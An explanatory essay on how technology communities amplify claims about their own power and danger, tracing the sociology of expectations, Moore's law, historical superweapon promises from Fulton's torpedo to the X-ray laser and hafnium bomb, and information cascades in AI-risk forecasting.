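# How technology communities amplify claims about their own power and danger, and how the idea of AI as a superweapon spreads

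## What does it mean for a community to amplify its own claims?

A technology community amplifies a claim about its own work when its members, by repeating the claim and acting on it, make it look better supported than it was at the start. People who build a new technology are usually the first to describe what it will do, and they often predict very large effects. Engineers and executives in artificial intelligence (AI) have told investors, governments and the public that their work could end disease, replace most human labour, decide wars or kill everyone. Sociologists have studied how communities amplify their claims since the early 1990s, in fields including industrial filters.

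In the simplest case, a few engineers found a company and announce that within ten years they will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Nobody can test the claim, because the system does not exist. An investor decides that missing the next great industry would be worse than losing one investment, and puts in money. The company uses it to hire. People who find the claim absurd seldom apply, so most of the new staff already believe it, and their salaries and shares now depend on it. They repeat it at conferences, to reporters and to friends at rival firms. An outsider sees several hundred clever people and a great deal of money behind the idea, and takes the number of believers as evidence that it is sound. The founders point to the same people when they ask for a larger investment.

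Nothing in that sequence tested whether AGI was ten years away. The outsider's step may involve an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, or an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people repeat it more often. But money also buys computers and research, and research sometimes succeeds, so real evidence can enter the loop through the staff's work. In a growing field, cascades and real progress happen together. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) cites figures showing that private investment in AI reached about $93.5 billion in 2022, 18 times its 2013 level. Nobody can tell from that sum how much of the growth came from better systems and how much from amplified claims.

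### The vocabulary

Hype is promotion that raises expectations of a technology beyond what the evidence at the time supports. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, described self-driving as almost a solved problem in 2015. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in 2017 that the industry could achieve it right away. Thais lists both statements as hype, and fairly, since neither man had a car that could drive itself. Driverless taxis have since begun to carry paying passengers in several American cities. Their success is a good reason not to treat "hype" as a synonym for "false", though it does not make the earlier statements careful forecasts.

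Thais applies a stricter standard, counting any claim about what an AI system can do as hype unless reproducible research or rigorous theory supports it. By that definition, a scientist's sober guess can be hype even if the scientist has nothing to sell, so the word is less useful for telling salesmanship from honest error.

A doom claim is a claim that a technology could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People in the field often state their own probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe, which they call p(doom). This probability is a personal judgement and, unlike an insurer's estimate of house fires, is not based on a record of past cases. Many doom claims concern superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI, which, as Thais points out, has no agreed scientific definition.

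A superweapon is a weapon that people believe will by itself give its owner victory or lasting dominance. Because the definition depends on belief, a superweapon may turn out to be an ordinary weapon or not work at all. A frontier laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations studies such claims. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) set out the field's programme in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. It starts from the idea that a statement about a technology's future is also an act in the present. Laboratory heads use expectations to choose projects, ministries to justify budgets, and firms to attract partners. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, observed that expectations matter most before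 a product reaches the market, when nobody has yet shown that it is useful and investors must keep paying anyway. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, goes further and treats promises as part of research, rather than only an aid to it as others had.

Scholars in this field have mostly found that technologies fall short of their early promises. The Expectations Network, a research group formed in 2002, reports that early hype in areas such as stem cells and nanotechnology often proves vastly out of proportion to the results. This pattern is a reason for caution about the next promise, but it cannot settle the merits of a particular one.

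Harro van Lente, who co-wrote the 2006 editorial, had described the field's best-known mechanism in his doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993). He studied a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology (fine filters for liquids and gases) and the international race to build high-definition television. His central claim was that promises turn into requirements. When someone says that membranes will be important, people in industry hear a call to act, as van Lente noted in *Forceful Futures* (2000). They seldom treat the statement as a forecast to check in ten years' time.

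The conversion happens in steps. Specialists describe membranes as promising, and a few firms and funding bodies agree. Managers elsewhere stop asking whether membranes will matter and start asking what Shell is planning, what Japan is paying for and how far the Californian companies have got. Each firm that joins gives the others another reason to join. Funding bodies set targets, researchers report their progress against them, and a firm that stays out now has to explain why. Van Lente found that even his own work contributed to the process. One interviewee told him that if a university was already writing the history of membrane technology, there must be something in it.

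He saw a more general promise behind the particular one, the common conviction that technology will progress. Officials who hold this conviction already assume that some new technology is bound to become important, and they only need specialists to tell them which.

Desalination plants all over the world use membranes to turn seawater into drinking water, so the technology was not a bubble. Van Lente explained why so many people committed themselves to it before they could know it would succeed.

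### Moore's law

Computer chips are a clearer example than filters because the promise included a number. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote a magazine article about the next ten years of integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on one piece of silicon. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that he plotted a few data points, saw that the number of components on a chip had doubled about every year since 1959, and extended the line. Starting from 60 components in 1965, ten doublings give 60 × 2¹⁰, or about 61,000, in 1975. Chips stayed close to the line over that decade. In 1975 Moore slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, and the name "Moore's law" came into use.

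In Moore's account, the chip industry did not analyse its own pace in the early years, but then it noticed the pattern and deliberately tried to continue it. Later the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote the trend into a published roadmap, with a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years. Each firm now knew what its rivals were aiming at, and that falling behind the leading edge meant higher costs and weaker products. So firms tried to get a little ahead, and the interval between generations shrank from three years to two. Moore considered this a strong example of how awareness of the trend had driven the industry.

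In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody argues that the forecast binds firms that never agreed to it because they need to coordinate. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and different firms supply the tools and materials for them. These firms have to plan far ahead without fully seeing one another's work, so they need a common target. Even chief executives feel they have no choice about the target, because they believe their collaborators and competitors have no choice either.

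Mody also notes that people have continually reformulated the law to keep it accurate. This weakens the example, because an industry can hardly fail to obey some version of a law that changes so much. Moore gives two years as his revised doubling time, whereas Schaller's 1996 course paper, *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, gives eighteen months. Over a decade, doubling every year multiplies the number of components by about 1,000, every eighteen months by about 100, and every two years by 32.

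Not every forecast of this kind becomes a requirement, because physics and cost limit what a forecast can bring about. In his 1975 talk Moore also remarked that wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, had been growing about as fast as the chips and would keep growing. A colleague at Intel, the company Moore had co-founded, later pointed out that on this trend wafers would be 57 inches across by the year 2000. Nobody made one that size. The large wafers in Moore's 2006 account measure 300 millimetres, or about 12 inches. Moore was a respected forecaster, but the industry organised itself around only one of the two trends he extended in that talk.

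### Self-reinforcing and self-fulfilling beliefs

Moore once called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", in a remark that Schaller quotes, and the Computer History Museum's *1965*, an online account of the prediction, uses the same phrase. It comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, who used it more narrowly in 1948 for a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a bank run. A sound bank has lent out most of its deposits, as banks normally do. When a rumour spreads that it is about to fail, the depositors all try to withdraw their money on the same day, and the bank fails. If the bank had already been insolvent, the rumour would not have been a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, because it would have been true from the start.

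Moore's law is a doubtful case by this standard. Chips followed the predicted trend for years before the industry set out to follow it, so the forecast was not clearly false when Moore made it. His evidence supports the more modest claim that belief in the trend later helped to prolong it and, for a time, speed it up.

A belief is self-reinforcing when expressing it produces more reasons or pressure to hold it, whether or not it is true. At the imaginary AGI company, each colleague who says that AGI is near makes it a little more awkward for the next to disagree, so confidence can grow for years without any improvement in the company's software. In Merton's example, by contrast, the rumour changed the bank itself. The two effects can also occur together, since excitement about AGI may attract money for the computers that bring AGI closer. Confidence and the systems' abilities will then both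 be rising, so an observer has to measure them separately.

### Criti-hype and wishful worries

A technology's opponents can amplify claims about it too. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and turns them into fears. Suppose a firm tells advertisers that its software can steer what people buy. A critic who warns that the same software can steer what people think is turning the firm's claim into a warning, though neither of them has checked how well the software works.

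Vinsel connects this with "wishful worries", the historian David Brock's phrase for anxieties about problems that it would be nice to have. If nobody can produce genetically perfected children, a panel that debates their rights is discussing a wishful worry, and it has less time for the problems of existing clinics. In introducing Vinsel's essay, Vice admitted that its own technology desk was often fond of criti-hype. It also blurred the idea somewhat by attributing the frightening stories to people who are selling something, when Vinsel was writing mainly about critics, who repeat the sellers' boasts without having a product to sell.

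Hopeful and alarming forecasts about AI can rest on the same assumption about its power. A forecast usually covers both how much the technology will be able to do and who, if anyone, will be able to direct it. "AI will cure every disease" and "AI will kill everyone" both assume that AI will be very powerful, but they differ on whether people will control it. A listener who accepts the warning's claim about power but not its claim about control may conclude that the technology is well worth owning.

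In *Future Fatigue*, Salvaggio (2025) makes a similar complaint about public debate. He argues that utopians and dystopians respond to the only picture of the future available and neglect present harms. He was writing about "hype studies", a field that several scholars are trying to establish, including Jascha Bareis, who has studied the hype around ChatGPT.

Thais finds the shared assumption in the way developers and critics alike describe AI in magical or superhuman terms. One of her examples is a DeepMind paper that called a program for the board game Go "superhuman". This is a weak example, because the program did play Go better than any person. Calling a warning criti-hype raises a similar problem. "Inflated" is part of the definition, so anyone who uses the term has already decided that the technology is less powerful than the warning assumes, and that decision needs evidence about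 the technology. If the power is real, the promoter and the alarmed critic are both right about it, and there is nothing wrong with their agreeing.

### Spread and truth

Showing that a belief spread through funding, recruitment and repetition does not show that it is false. Thinking otherwise is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. But knowing how a belief spread can remove a reason for holding it. If the engineers at an AI company would say that AGI is near whether or not it was, then the number who say so is very weak evidence, and an outsider has to look at what the systems do. An investor who cites the number of believers therefore gives little support for the claim, but a sceptic who points to the investor's financial interest has not refuted it.

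How wild a claim sounds is also a poor guide to its accuracy. Moore remembered a panel of chip executives in New York in 1964. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments forecast that in about ten years the industry would make 750 million logic gates (the basic switching circuits of a computer) a year, which Moore thought perceptive. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse, considered the wild man of the group, said that manufacturers would get 250,000 gates on a single wafer. Moore and his colleagues, who were struggling to produce a handful, thought this ridiculous. A third speaker put the cost of a finished wafer at $10. Together, the three forecasts implied that the entire industry would spend only $30,000 a year on manufacturing, so at least one had to be wrong. The industry did reach 250,000 gates per wafer, and Haggerty's forecast was the one that proved far too low.

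## Did the builders of earlier weapons overestimate them?

For more than two centuries, inventors have promised weapons that would end war. H. Bruce Franklin's *War Stars* (1988) traces the American history of this promise from Robert Fulton's eighteenth-century submarine to the missile shield that President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983. Franklin, who taught English and American studies at Rutgers University, drew on military history and more than 200 novels and films. He argued that Americans have repeatedly expected a new weapon, usually a "defensive" one, to both abolish war and spread American ideals, and that when one weapon failed to do this, they placed the same hope in another.

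Franklin also argued that a few people had to imagine these weapons before anyone could build them, and that a much larger number then had to imagine a future with the weapons and find it attractive (from the book's introduction, quoted in Gray 1994, *There Will Be War!*). Popular fiction helped them imagine it. In Frank Stockton's novel *The Great War Syndicate* (1889), a bomb that can destroy a city frightens every nation into peace, and they all start teaching English in their schools. Roy Norton's *The Vanishing Fleets* (1907), in which the United States has radioactive weapons called "peacemakers", first ran in Sunday magazines with about a million subscribers (Fraser 2020, *The 19th-century origins of nuclear deterrence*).

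It is hard to say how much such stories influenced anyone with power. Fraser connects them with Harry Truman, the president who ordered the atomic bombings. Truman subscribed to *McClure's Magazine*, which in 1910 printed a Jack London story in which germ warfare kills everyone in China and world peace follows. But the letter mentioning the subscription dates from 1913, and Fraser can say only that Truman probably read the story. Kirkus Reviews (1988) complained that Franklin stretched his point by adding so much science fiction, and even a video game, when the real inventors and officers would have been enough. The complaint is fair about causes, since a novel's popularity does not show that it affected military spending. The inventors' own claims are better evidence, because some of them led to tests.

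### Torpedoes and bombers

Fulton expected his submarine, his torpedo and his steam warship to bring an Age of Reason without kings or wars. When a British agent approached him, he asked for £10,000 to come to England and £100,000 for the submarine, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Catamaran Expeditions* (1944). His torpedo was what sailors now call a mine. A defender could anchor it in a harbour, or a crew in a rowing boat could harpoon it to a ship's hull. Fulton calculated that 2,000 such boats with 24,000 men could command the English Channel, and that whoever controlled the Channel's trade would control Britain.

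President Thomas Jefferson liked the idea for defending harbours but told Fulton that he would not rely on it alone. In 1810 Congress voted $5,000 for a trial, which *Torpedo War* (Sharp, 2017) describes from the navy's records. The target was the Argus, a small warship in New York's East River. Its crew hung a weighted net from the bow and floated spare spars around the hull. The rules barred the crew from firing their guns, but Fulton's men still failed to reach the ship's side. The observers decided that the system had not been demonstrated well enough for the government to depend on it. Commodore John Rodgers, who organised the defence, wrote that Fulton had deceived himself and everyone who relied on his scheme.

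Rodgers was hardly neutral, because Fulton had been telling the public that torpedoes would make a navy unnecessary, and Rodgers had vowed beforehand that they would fail. The observers' verdict is stronger evidence, because many of them were Fulton's friends or acquaintances. Fulton admitted that his men had carried out the experiments badly and complained that the navy had not told him about its defences. According to the Submarine Force Museum, he never stopped believing that torpedoes could end naval war. In October 1864, almost fifty years after his death, a Union officer used a torpedo to sink the Confederate ship Albemarle. Fulton was right that a small boat could destroy a warship with an underwater charge, but navies adopted the weapon and went on fighting.

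Billy Mitchell, an American general who had commanded air units in the First World War, made similar promises for the bomber. He used newsreels and popular magazines to present air power as a weapon for peace. Call (1997) found in *A People's Air Force* that isolationism and dislike of the military limited his success until the Second World War. In Britain, the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin thought the bomber was just as powerful but saw it as a danger. He warned Parliament in 1932 that air forces would wipe out European civilisation in the next war.

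Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, which quotes Baldwin, points out that Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations within about a decade. It estimates that the Second World War killed about seven per cent of Europeans, roughly the same share as the seventeenth-century Thirty Years' War. The essay is a polemic against predictions of technological catastrophe, and overall death rates show little about the effects of bombers. Still, bombing destroyed whole cities without ending war or civilisation.

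### The atomic bomb

The scientists who first called for an atomic bomb were right that one could be built. H. G. Wells had imagined such a bomb in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read in 1932. The following year Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed industrial-scale atomic power as "moonshine", and he began looking for a way round the objection. If an atom that absorbed one neutron (an uncharged particle from the nucleus) broke up and released two, each of those could break up another atom. The number of neutrons would double at every step, and a large enough lump of the material would release enormous energy. Szilard patented this chain reaction and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he could not find an element that did this, and in December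 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

A few weeks later Szilard learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled that everything Wells had predicted suddenly seemed real. He wanted the physicist Enrico Fermi to keep the possibility secret, and Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When Szilard and a colleague, Isidor Rabi, asked him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. As Szilard saw it, both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

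An experiment soon settled part of the argument. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend and rented a gram of radium, and in one afternoon, on 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn detected neutrons coming out of split uranium. Fermi found them too, using a completely different experiment. Even so, that spring Szilard and Fermi both mistakenly believed that uranium mixed with water would sustain a chain reaction, until a visiting physicist, George Placzek, showed them why it would not. Szilard then calculated that graphite would work better than water.

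Officials were slow to take up the claim. Fermi briefed a navy committee, but nothing came of it. In July a navy adviser told Szilard that there was almost no way to fund such research. The letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 was therefore an attempt to bypass the departments. Szilard drafted long and short versions because none of the scientists knew how much the president would read about uranium. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, delivered the long version in October, and Roosevelt appointed a committee. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 and destroyed two Japanese cities in August.

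The scientists were much less accurate about their rivals. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the project, told Makhijani that he and his colleagues had always worried about Werner Heisenberg and the other German physicists, but never about a Japanese bomb. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that the Germans would probably be dropping atomic bombs in 1943 if they knew what the Americans knew. He had no intelligence about the German programme. He had assumed that German physicists were as able as his own and had started earlier.

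American fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1942, when the two countries had reached a similar stage. But by the end of that year the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. They kept up a small research programme and built nothing like the American factories. British intelligence had concluded this by the end of 1943, but General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, replied that he could not accept the conclusion while any doubt remained. In late 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific leader of a mission that searched captured German laboratories, found that there was no bomb and no prospect of one. He later told the Senate that leading German physicists had thought such weapons were a hundred years away, as Time reported. The American fear had continued for about a year after the evidence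 pointed the other way. Officials made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they feared a "missile gap" that did not exist.

The atomic bomb's makers also hoped it would change war itself. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed it, recalled in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (1953) thinking that it might end wars like the one just fought. According to History News Network, the diplomat Paul Nitze concluded after inspecting Hiroshima that atomic bombs were not the decisive weapons the scientists had claimed. The strategist Bernard Brodie took their power more seriously. In a 1946 passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, and from then on must be to avert them.

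Brodie's view has held up better than Nitze's. The atomic bomb is the only weapon in this section that deserved the fear and hope people attached to it. The great powers have not fought another world war since 1945, though scholars still argue over how much the bomb contributed to this. It did not give the United States lasting dominance. The American monopoly ended after four years, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, and both countries later fought conventional wars that their nuclear weapons did not win for them.

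### The X-ray laser

Edward Teller helped found the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. In the 1980s he promoted its most ambitious project, a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. The design surrounded a bomb with thin metal rods, each pointing at an enemy missile. Just before the explosion vaporised them, the rods would turn some of its radiation into narrow X-ray beams. Air absorbs X-rays, so the weapon would have to work in space.

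In a March 1983 speech, Reagan called for a shield that would make nuclear missiles useless. The plan became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". The jacket of *Star Warriors* (Broad, 1985) credits Livermore's young physicists with inspiring the proposal, but there were other candidates for such a shield. The Pentagon's research agency had calculated in the early 1980s that 24 chemical lasers in low orbit could seriously weaken a Soviet missile attack, according to a sympathetic account from the Reagan Library (2025), but the Pentagon had shown little enthusiasm. In that account, Reagan's speech gave scattered programmes a common purpose, which it could do without any new experimental result.

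Broad's later book *Teller's War* (1992) describes what happened inside the laboratory. In December 1983, after an underground test in Nevada, Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser that the X-ray laser was entering its engineering phase, which implied that the physicists had finished their part. Roy Woodruff, who was in charge of weapons work at Livermore, thought the statement was badly wrong and drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director would not let him send it. A year later Teller told Nitze, by then an arms control adviser, that one laser the size of an office desk might be able to shoot down the entire Soviet force of land-based missiles. Woodruff objected again, without success, and resigned his post in 1985.

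Physicists at Los Alamos, the rival weapons laboratory, doubted the test results. They suspected that mirrors inside the measuring instruments were glowing under the bomb's radiation and making the beam look brighter than it was. After Livermore changed its instruments, it found that the beam was much dimmer than its physicists had believed. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society reported that scientists still had to confirm many of the basic physical ideas before anyone could judge the laser as a weapon. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 without having built the laser weapon.

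Teller had experimental results, but he described a possible future device in terms that could lead a busy official to think it was nearly ready. Woodruff, the person best placed to correct him, worked in the same building. Secrecy made the problem worse, because Woodruff could not publish his objections and outside physicists could not see the data.

Other insiders also had doubts about missile defence. The Potomac Institute's *Sword of Heat* describes Gerold Yonas, the chief scientist of SDI, as unsure that it was the answer to the nuclear threat. In *Urges to violence*, Latiff (2022) recalls a related project from his time in the Pentagon's SDI office, an aircraft that would cross the world at enormous speed. In 1986 he and his fellow officers spent days on a few words about it for a presidential speech. The government was advertising the aircraft as three years away, but Ben Rich, a celebrated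 aircraft engineer at Lockheed, doubted that anyone could build it in fifty years. Latiff also mentions supporters who still believe that SDI ended the Cold War by convincing the Soviet Union it could not win. Even if they are right, Soviet leaders were responding to the prospect of a shield, and their response is not evidence that it would have worked.

### Learning to feel safe at Livermore

While Teller and Woodruff's dispute was becoming public, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson was living among the laboratory's staff. He had campaigned against nuclear weapons and wanted to know how the people who designed them lived with the work. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he reported that they were neither unusually warlike nor secretly anguished. They included liberals, conservatives and regular churchgoers, and most had come to believe that the weapons kept the superpowers at peace.

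Few of the designers had arrived with a worked-out view of deterrence. They learned one on the job, from older colleagues and from the shared burden of secrecy. Nuclear tests mattered most. A team might spend a year or more preparing a test, anxious that the device would fail. When it exploded as predicted, its designers felt that they could control it. Gusterson compared the experience to a rite of initiation. He also studied the local anti-nuclear activists and found that they had learned their fear in much the same way, from one another and from shared rituals.

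Working closely on a terrible technology does not by itself make people predict catastrophe, and a community can strengthen its members' sense of safety as well as their dread. But the views of Livermore's scientists were closer to a doom claim than they look. The scientists believed fully in the bomb's power, and felt safe because they thought the weapons too destructive for anyone to use. They disagreed with the protesters about whether people could control the bomb. Gusterson also met mainly those who had stayed. Anyone the work frightened could refuse the job or leave it, so the calm he saw would partly reflect who took the job and stayed.

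### The hafnium bomb

A smaller American project began with a dental X-ray machine. The nuclei of one form of the metal hafnium hold extra energy and release it slowly, half of them over 31 years. One gram stores roughly as much energy as 300 kilograms of TNT. In 1999 Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, reported that X-rays from the machine had made a sample release its energy slightly faster. If someone could make a sample release all its energy at once, a grenade might have the force of a very large bomb.

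Physicists from three national laboratories, including Livermore, tried to repeat Collins's result at Argonne with a far more intense source of X-rays, which should have produced an obvious effect if he was right. In 2001 they reported no effect. Collins's group kept reporting positive results, and the Pentagon's research agency kept funding hafnium work, but no weapon came of it. In *Imaginary Weapons* (2006), Sharon Weinberger described officials who thought the possible reward was large enough to justify the work even though success was very unlikely. That reasoning allowed the project to survive a failed replication.

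Szilard had also started with very little money and an idea that most physicists thought fanciful. But Fermi, who doubted him, saw the same neutrons in a different experiment, while Collins's critics ran a better experiment than his and found no effect. Even if the effect had been confirmed, hafnium would have been a long way from a bomb, because the released energy would also have had to set off the neighbouring nuclei. Szilard had understood in 1933 that he needed a chain reaction, but the hafnium project had no convincing way to get one.

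### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

Since the early 1990s, American security writers have predicted an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computer networks that would cripple the country. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then secretary of defense, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers might derail trains, poison water supplies and shut down the power grid. Officials, journalists and companies that sold security software repeated such warnings.

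Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins, in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), compared warnings about cyber threats to the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They argued that in both cases officials asked the public to trust evidence it could not see, and the people raising the alarm often stood to gain budgets or contracts. They wanted the government to release enough evidence for outsiders to judge the threat, and they did not claim it was imaginary.

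In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011), the communication scholar Sean Lawson examined the assumption that an attack on infrastructure would bring society down. He studied blackouts, natural disasters and the bombing of cities, and found that people seldom panicked and usually helped one another and began repairs. Lawson noted that the air power theorists of the 1920s and 1930s had made the same assumption about bombers, treating a modern society as a machine that would stop if an enemy hit the right part.

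The nearest thing to a trial of a cyber Pearl Harbor was Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel made it. Stuxnet proved that software could wreck heavy machinery, so the danger was not pure fantasy. But the political scientist Jon Lindsay found in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that the attack had needed detailed intelligence, rare skills and long preparation, and had only slowed the Iranian programme for a time. Such a weapon helped strong states more than the weak or unknown attackers in the usual warnings.

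The predicted catastrophe had not happened by the time these authors wrote, which counts against claims that it was imminent. But defenders may have listened to the warnings, or capable states may have chosen not to attack. Lindsay's conclusion also depends on how much skilled labour an attack like Stuxnet needed, and by 2026 AI systems had begun to do some of the work of breaking into computer networks.

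### What can four famous cases show?

People remember the atomic bomb because it worked, and the X-ray laser and the hafnium bomb because they failed in embarrassing ways. Cases chosen for their fame cannot show how often weapon builders exaggerate, so one real success among four stories does not mean that a quarter of such claims are true. To estimate the rate, a historian would need a complete list of claims from some period, such as every proposal sent to a wartime research office, with the outcome of each. The four cases are also not independent, since Teller had a part in two of them and officials who remembered 1945 had reason to take the next physicist seriously.

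These cases show that a claim about a weapon contains several judgements, and that the same people can be right about one and wrong about another. The atomic scientists were right about the physics, too hopeful about the end of war, and badly wrong about Germany. Fulton's torpedo and Stuxnet both worked as devices, but people exaggerated what they would do to nations. In the hafnium case, the physical effect itself did not exist. Asking only whether builders overestimate their weapons misses these differences.

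The record of earlier failures would also have been a poor guide to the atomic bomb. In December 1938, anyone who knew about Fulton's promises and Rutherford's verdict had good reason to dismiss the bomb, and even Szilard had given up on the chain reaction. Ten weeks later, he and Zinn detected neutrons from uranium fission, which suggested that a chain reaction was possible.

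## How can a group's confidence rise faster than its evidence?

Szilard and Zinn found the neutrons they were looking for in one afternoon, using a gram of radium. No similar experiment can show whether AI will outperform people in ten years, or whether people could control it if it did. When direct evidence is this scarce, people reasonably consider what others believe, but those others may have formed their beliefs the same way.

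### The third investor

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* how copying can hide evidence even when everyone is rational. Suppose investors decide one after another whether to back an AI company. The company is equally likely to be sound or worthless, and is worth backing only if the chance that it is sound is above 50 per cent. Each investor's private research gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. Each can see what the earlier investors chose, but not what their research found.

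The first investor has only her own research, so she follows it, and everyone after her can tell from her choice what she found. Suppose she invests. If the second investor's research is also favourable, he invests too. If it is unfavourable, the two findings cancel out and he decides by tossing a coin.

Now suppose both have invested, and the third investor's own research tells her that the company is worthless. She works out how likely two investments in a row would be in each case:

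- If the company is sound: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595
- If the company is worthless: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195

The brackets cover the second investor, who invests if his research was favourable, or if it was unfavourable and he won the coin toss. Two investments are about three times as likely if the company is sound as if it is unsound. The third investor's own unfavourable finding is only 7/3 times as likely if the company is unsound, so she still puts the chance that it is sound at about 57 per cent, and she invests.

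She would also have invested if her research had been favourable, so the fourth investor learns nothing from her choice. He can learn only from the same two earlier choices she did, so he invests too, as does everyone after him. This is called an information cascade. If the first two investors disagree, which happens 21 per cent of the time, the third is in the same position as the first. The chance that ten investors decide without starting a cascade is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04 per cent.

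A cascade can just as easily start with two refusals, and the calculation is the same. In either case, about 25 per cent of cascades settle on the wrong answer (0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195)). If a hundred investors pooled their research and took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. In a cascade, the same hundred are right about 75 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the first investor on her own.

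Anyone who understands the queue, including the investors in this model, knows that only the first two choices carried information and will put the chance of success at 75 per cent however many people join. A spectator becomes overconfident by seeing a hundred investors and assuming that each investigated separately.

The agreement is also fragile. An investor whose research was right 80 per cent of the time would trust it over the choices of the people ahead of her, and if the others knew how good her research was, her refusal to follow would make them reconsider. Bikhchandani and colleagues also point out that if people could see one another's findings as well as their choices, a long enough run of contrary findings would change the group's mind. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced such cascades in a laboratory in 1997, with volunteers who had to guess which of two urns the experimenters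 were drawing from. In real communities, people argue, change their minds and hear some of one another's reasons, which makes a lasting mistake less likely than in a queue.

### Ten people and two reports

The spectator's mistake can be very large. Suppose a spectator thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the claim "AI will cause a catastrophe" is true, or odds of 1 to 99. She reads two independent reports, each with evidence twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. Each report doubles the odds, so they reach 4 to 99, a probability of about 4 per cent.

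Suppose instead that she never sees the reports, but hears from ten acquaintances who are worried about AI. All ten have read only those two reports. If she counts them as ten independent sources, she doubles the odds ten times and gets 1,024 to 99, or about 91 per cent, even though the evidence is still the same two reports.

Most real groups fall somewhere in between. If eight of the ten had each done a small check, each raising the odds by a tenth, the listener should put the probability at about 8 per cent. If all ten had investigated the question separately, 91 per cent would be correct, and a critic who dismissed them as an echo chamber would be making the larger error. The listener therefore has to find out where her acquaintances got their opinions.

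Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, thought that few people concerned with AI who quoted a date for the arrival of AGI, or something like it, had worked it out themselves. He suspected that they were treating one another's forecasts as independent when they all drew on the same ten or so people.

That October, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk, answered a survey about whom they deferred to on AI timelines. They could name a first, second and third choice. The two most common answers were the respondents' own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report that used comparisons with the human brain to estimate when AI would arrive. Each came up at least twice as often as any of the remaining answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky,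 four other well-known writers on AI risk, came next. The order hardly changed when first choices counted for more than third choices.

Cotra and Karnofsky both worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research on AI risk. The survey's organisers grouped Christiano with them because all three relied on similar assumptions. These three were among the five people respondents named most often, but they amounted to fewer than three independent sources.

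This supports part of Clarke's suspicion, though the sample was small and self-selected, and the survey did not measure how much weight respondents gave to each person. Many said they had thought the question through themselves, which is evidence against his suspicion. But people on these forums admire independence, and a respondent may sincerely report a view as her own when it began as a number she heard from Cotra. It is not foolish to defer to someone who has spent months on a question, but it is a mistake to count her followers as further evidence that she is right.

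### Pressure to agree

Everyone in the investment queue acts on what they really think. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) considers what happens when people also care how others see them. It starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The more often people hear about a danger, the more easily they recall it and the more likely it seems, so they talk about it more. Hearing one person repeat a claim can have some of the same effect as hearing a second person agree with it.

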